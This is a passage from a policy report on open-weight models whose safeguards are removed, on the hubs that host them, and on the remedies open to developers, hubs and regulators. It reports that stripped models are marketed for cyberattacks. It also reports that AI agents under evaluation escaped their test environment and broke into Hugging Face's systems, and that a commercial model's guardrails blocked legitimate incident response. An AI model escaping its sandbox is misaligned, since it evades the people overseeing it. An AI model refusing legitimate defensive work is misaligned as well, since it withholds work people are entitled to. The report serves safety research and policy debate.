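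The number of test requests matters too. If a model complies with 20% of 50 requests, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. That was enough for Sokhansanj to distinguish 19% from 80%, but it would easily miss an accidental rise from 20% to 25%. Reliably detecting that rise would take roughly 1,100 independent requests per model, or fewer if both models answer the same ones. A sensible check therefore runs the same large set of requests several times on both the parent and the derivative, and includes harmless requests to catch models that refuse everything.

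### Repairing a fine-tune

Han and Takahashi also tried to restore lost safeguards without retraining. They used the original model to compute a small adapter that anyone can load with a fine-tune of the same base. The table shows average safety scores and how the adapter changed a separate 100-point score for accepting harmless requests.

| Model group | Original | Derivatives | Derivatives with adapter | Change in acceptance of harmless requests |
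|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.2 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 | −7.6 |

The adapter raised the average safety score in all four groups, but the models, especially the largest ones, also refused more harmless requests. The size of the gains is uncertain. Han and Takahashi took the majority verdict of three AI judges, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of responses. In some groups, using a single judge could turn the safety gain into a loss.

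Wang and colleagues' adapter produced a clearer improvement, cutting the average unsafe compliance rate of their fine-tunes from 39.9% to 28.4%, below the models' 32.2% before fine-tuning. Accuracy on the four tasks was almost unchanged at 90.1%. The adapter must be adjusted to each fine-tune with a few safety examples, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether it increased refusals of harmless requests.

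Both adapters work only within a compatible model family, so anyone who wants to repair a derivative has to know which family it comes from. The adapters can help an organisation that wants a safer model, but someone who wants one without safeguards can leave the adapter out.

### Image models

Sokhansanj and Lin and colleagues studied text-generating models, so we can infer little about image generators from their counts. In July 2026, the non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine most-used image-editing tools on Hugging Face. Stan's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026) reports that seven produced a fake nude of a woman from a plain request. Stan adds that only 3% of tools had any moderation, a share that must come from a larger group than the nine. ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, also mentions nude images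 of minors. Loupia's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission.

AI Forensics tested complete applications running on the hub and found that most of the popular ones would make such images. The tests did not determine whether someone had removed safeguards from the underlying models or whether those models had never had any.

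## What developers, hubs and regulators can do

Developers have the most control over a model before they publish its weights. After that, hubs decide which derivatives to host, and regulators can impose duties on developers, hubs or the people who modify models. All of these measures are incomplete, mostly because someone who already has the weights can ignore them.

### Testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

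Ordinary safety tests measure how the official version of a model behaves. A developer who plans to release the weights also needs to know what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. The developer can test this on an internal copy that no longer refuses before deciding whether to publish. Casper and colleagues consider such tests necessary for judging the real-world risks of modified models, and list them among the field's open problems.

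The developer then has to decide what level of dangerous capability calls for precautions. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint project of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that this level should be lower when the weights will be public. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tolerate somewhat more dangerous capabilities because filters and restricted access reduce the risk, but a publisher of weights can't rely on those protections. Waiting is also the easier mistake to correct, since a developer can publish weights later but can't take them back.

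Z.ai took some of this advice with GLM-5.3, its 2026 open-weight model. It published benchmark scores first and released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Even so, by early October other people had published derivatives with the safeguards removed, including one marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, it complied with every harmful request when its safeguards were removed. Testing can reveal such problems, but it reduces the risk only if the developer is willing to change the model or keep the weights private.

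### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Removing safeguards stops a model from refusing requests, but it doesn't supply knowledge the model never learned. Anyone who wanted the missing capability would have to find that material and train the model on it.

Casper and colleagues review mixed evidence on filtering training data. In several experiments, filtering substantially reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. One filtering process used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, though it discarded many harmless documents. An attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work best on entire fields of science or engineering, and poorly on niche topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. Nobody yet knows how well it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders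 need much of the same knowledge. This gap is serious because some stripped models are advertised for hacking. Filtering also cannot change models that are already public.

The other approach is to train models so that their safeguards are harder to remove. Casper and colleagues write that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removal require substantial resources. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that earlier defences weaken when attackers adapt. It also reports that a new defence made seven of eight models much less reliable on dangerous questions after their safeguards were removed, but did not reliably prevent correct answers.

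Making a model harder to modify may deter people who would otherwise do it themselves. It has less effect across the hub as a whole, because once one person uploads a modified version, everyone else can download it.

### Licences and use policies

A developer can forbid harmful uses in the licence or in a separate use policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found an explicit licence for 85.0% but a use policy for only 21.2%. Permissive licences, which generally allow any use, covered 61.4%.

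Even where a use policy exists, it may be hard to enforce. Chae and colleagues give several reasons:

- A policy that sits behind a link may not bind someone who never agreed to it. US courts have generally been sceptical of such terms when users had no clear notice of them.
- A permissive licence can contradict the policy. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen, for example, but most Qwen models have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and the model cards don't mention the policy.
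- Copyright requires a human author, and courts have not settled whether it protects model weights at all.
- Developers usually can't see what people do with the model.

A licence might still help a developer get a derivative taken down. Hugging Face accepts copyright complaints, but the uploader can contest one, and the complainant then has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived copy of the policy with commentary. The developer would have to be willing to go to court, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. If the parent has a permissive licence, the derivative may not breach it, and many derivatives have looser licences than their parents.

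### What a hub could require

Hugging Face could refuse an upload until the uploader names a parent or states that the model has none. This would fill many of the gaps in family trees, but some uploaders might give false answers. Because the hub holds the weights, it could compare each new model with likely parents, as Bin Adil and Aamir's tool does, and ask the uploader about any mismatch. The tests of that tool were small, so the hub should not automatically penalize an uploader for a mismatch.

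The hub could also require a label on models whose safeguards have been removed. A company looking for a customer-service model would then be less likely to choose one by mistake. But a label wouldn't stop people who want such a model, and may help them find it. According to ConductAtlas, the policy also allows "unranking" content, a milder step than deleting it. Unranking presumably makes a repository less prominent while leaving the files available.

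A gated repository requires users to accept conditions before downloading. Some publishers of stripped models already gate theirs. Clicking an "agree" button is a weak barrier, but a hub could ask for proof of identity or a professional reason, which would let security researchers in while discouraging casual users. An approved user can still upload the weights again without a gate, so the hub would also have to look for copies.

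### Hugging Face's policy and the October removal

Hugging Face's content policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. ConductAtlas lists these among the clear violations that call for immediate action. Penalties include removing the content and suspending or closing the account.

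The word "designed" in Hugging Face's policy makes it unclear whether the policy covers most models with their safeguards removed. A model that answers every question will answer questions about hacking, but its maker may not have designed it for that. The policy is stricter about child sexual exploitation material and pro-terror material. Before uploading a model, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people could use it to generate either kind, whatever its maker intended. Hugging Face could write a similar rule for cyberattacks or weapons, and it reserves the right to moderate further kinds of content as machine learning advances.

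In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a derivative of GLM-5.3 that its publisher had marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same publisher still had other models with their safeguards removed on the hub, including another version of GLM-5.3. Other publishers on the hub also advertised models for offensive security. The makers of one said that in tests it had produced working ransomware and software that records keystrokes. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

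Hugging Face may simply act when someone complains. Its *Moderation* guide explains that a user reports a repository by choosing a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and that the report opens a public discussion. Each report covers one repository, so removing a model doesn't necessarily remove its copies. Enforcement has also been inconsistent where the rules are clearer. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes dozens of models that violate the hub's policy because they are explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities.

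### Would acting against a few accounts work?

Three accounts made about half of the repackaged copies of stripped models that 10a Labs found. If they stopped, the supply of new copies might fall by as much. For that to reduce access much, several things would have to be true:

1. Many people must get stripped models through these copies. This is likely for larger models that people run at home. But the three accounts' share of copies could differ a lot from their share of downloads, which matters more.

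2. Hugging Face must be able to act without doing much damage to legitimate work. Closing all three accounts would fail this test, because one of them mainly converts ordinary models. Removing only the stripped copies, or telling the accounts to stop making them, would avoid most of the damage.

3. The rules must cover someone who only converts another person's model. The ban on content designed for attacks fits a converter poorly. A clearer rule would say that nobody may repackage a model that the hub has removed or restricted.

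4. Other people must not quickly take over. This is the weakest part of the argument. Simple conversion is easy, and some 250 of the accounts that publish original stripped models already repackage models too. They might be slower or cover fewer models, but nobody has tested this.

5. Copies elsewhere must be harder to find or use. At present they probably are, at least for free downloads.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after Civitai, a hub popular for image models, announced a ban on models depicting real people, users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. They had time to do this because Civitai announced the ban in advance, and they had another large public hub to move to. People leaving Hugging Face would have no equally large alternative.

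Smaller alternatives do exist. PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean forum for AI developers, describes a members-only file-sharing archive meant to preserve models that might disappear. On 30 November it held 33 items, 23 of them stripped models. All 30 of the original repositories were still on Hugging Face the next day, without gates, so the archive added almost nothing to public access. But its members could keep those models in circulation if the originals were removed. A start-up also makes money from models without refusals, according to heise online (2026), a German technology news site.

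Removing copies of models that have had their safeguards stripped would probably make casual access harder for a while but barely affect determined users. Hugging Face could test this by restricting these copies and comparing total downloads of stripped models, including any replacements, before and after. Announcing the restriction months ahead would make the comparison unreliable.

### Should hubs host stripped models at all?

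The best practical argument for hosting them is that commercial models sometimes refuse legitimate work. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the agents carried out "tens of thousands of automated actions". Hugging Face's security team tried to use a leading American model in its response, but the model's guardrails interfered because, as the company put it in a statement quoted by The Stack, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 logs.

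This is strong evidence that defenders benefit from open-weight models, but weaker evidence that they benefit from models stripped of safeguards, because neither account describes the model as stripped. Defenders may only need a model that refuses less often, or one that verifies the user's identity.

Supporters also argue that a stripped model is not a weapon in itself. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that removing safeguards merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Most of the applications that 10a Labs found were not explicitly malicious, which partly supports this argument.

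The most common defence of hosting stripped models is probably that anyone can make one, so hosting changes little. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but says that offering the models to everyone on a mass scale is different. I find this convincing because downloading a finished model takes even less effort than making one with a free tool, and the surge in newly stripped models after such a tool appeared suggests that even modest effort had put many people off.

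Whether a hub should ban all models with removed safeguards remains an open question. Taking down models with little dangerous knowledge would hinder some research and prevent little harm. The case for restrictions is much stronger for models that can substantially help with cyberattacks or weapons, and requiring users to pass real checks before downloading them would preserve some legitimate access.

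### Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face

Nvidia may soon control these decisions. On 3 September 2026, it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The deal still needed regulatory clearance on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes the US Justice Department's questions, which concern competition rather than safety, including whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI.

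Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. The announcement also mentions safety and model evaluation as areas where Nvidia could help, but it includes no plan for models whose safeguards have been removed.

Nvidia has a reason to keep the hub large and permissive. In Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, the portfolio manager Jed Ellerbroek argues that cheaper, more competitive models would help Nvidia sell chips to more customers. But Nvidia also has more money for moderation than Hugging Face does, and more to lose if regulators blame the hub for an attack.

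### The EU's compute test

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has duties such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 use an indicative test under which a downstream modifier also becomes a provider if the modification used more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification.

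A standard estimate of training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token, with two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

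6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

One third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The fine-tune is therefore 500,000 times too small to meet the test. Its maker would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to meet it. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines set the threshold at one third of a fixed figure, 10²³ for a model of this kind. The fine-tune would still be about 70,000 times too small.

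The test is a reasonable way to spare small developers paperwork, but it fails as a safety test because removing safeguards takes very little compute compared with original training. Nearly every derivative discussed so far would fall below the compute threshold, including one that complies with every harmful request.

Other legal thresholds also depend on compute. Chae and colleagues note that EU and Californian law mainly require disclosure of safety risks for models trained with more than 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations respectively. The 8-billion-parameter model used about 1/14 of the EU figure and 1/140 of California's. A test based on behaviour, such as whether a modification makes a model much more likely to comply with unsafe requests, would fit the problem better. But regulators would have to choose the test requests and allow for noisy results, and someone would have to run the tests.

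### Bans in the EU and the debate in Washington

The EU has also begun to ban particular uses. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of people without their consent. The rule, described in the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It can apply to an app however little training went into it, so it avoids the weakness of the compute test. It fits the complete image-editing tools that AI Forensics tested on Hugging Face better than it fits a bare file of weights, which someone else must turn into an app.

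US policy is less settled. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models. A year later, the attack on Hugging Face revived an argument in Washington over whether to ban them, according to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI*. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models that could hack nearly as well as the leading models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Huang, by contrast, co-wrote an open letter defending open weights. The federal government had not imposed a general ban by early December 2026.

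A US ban could stop American companies from publishing new models and might restrict what Hugging Face, which is based in New York, can host. It could not recall existing copies or stop developers in other countries from publishing. Qwen and GLM both come from China, so much of the supply could continue through foreign sites. American defenders, however, might lose convenient access to the kind of model that Hugging Face used in July.

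### Proposals for better records and shared duties

Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" for each open-weight model. It would list the models and synthetic data that influenced the model, how its developers trained its safety behaviour, and its results in specific safety tests. Current model cards often include only a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing any test. They also want standard use policies, and licences written for open-weight models so that the licence and the policy no longer conflict.

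Safety cards would help most when developers weaken safeguards by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service has no reason to hide weakened safeguards, but it may never have checked for them. A required test could reveal the problem before anyone else builds on the model. Cards would help less with people who remove safeguards on purpose, since they usually advertise it already and could lie on the card if disclosure became inconvenient. Among the 500 models, Chae and colleagues found essentially no relationship between a model's downloads and how much safety and governance information its card contained, so popularity alone won't make the cards more complete.

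Tse and colleagues put more emphasis on cooperation after release. They cite a recommendation from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security. Cooperation matters because the original developer can publish a corrected model but can't make anyone switch to it. People who maintain popular derivatives would have to adopt the correction, and repackagers would have to replace their copies.

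A reliable family tree of models would make it much easier for a developer to warn the maintainers of affected models and for a hub to find copies of a model it had removed. However, the framework covers only models near the frontier of capability, and most derivatives on Hugging Face are well below that.
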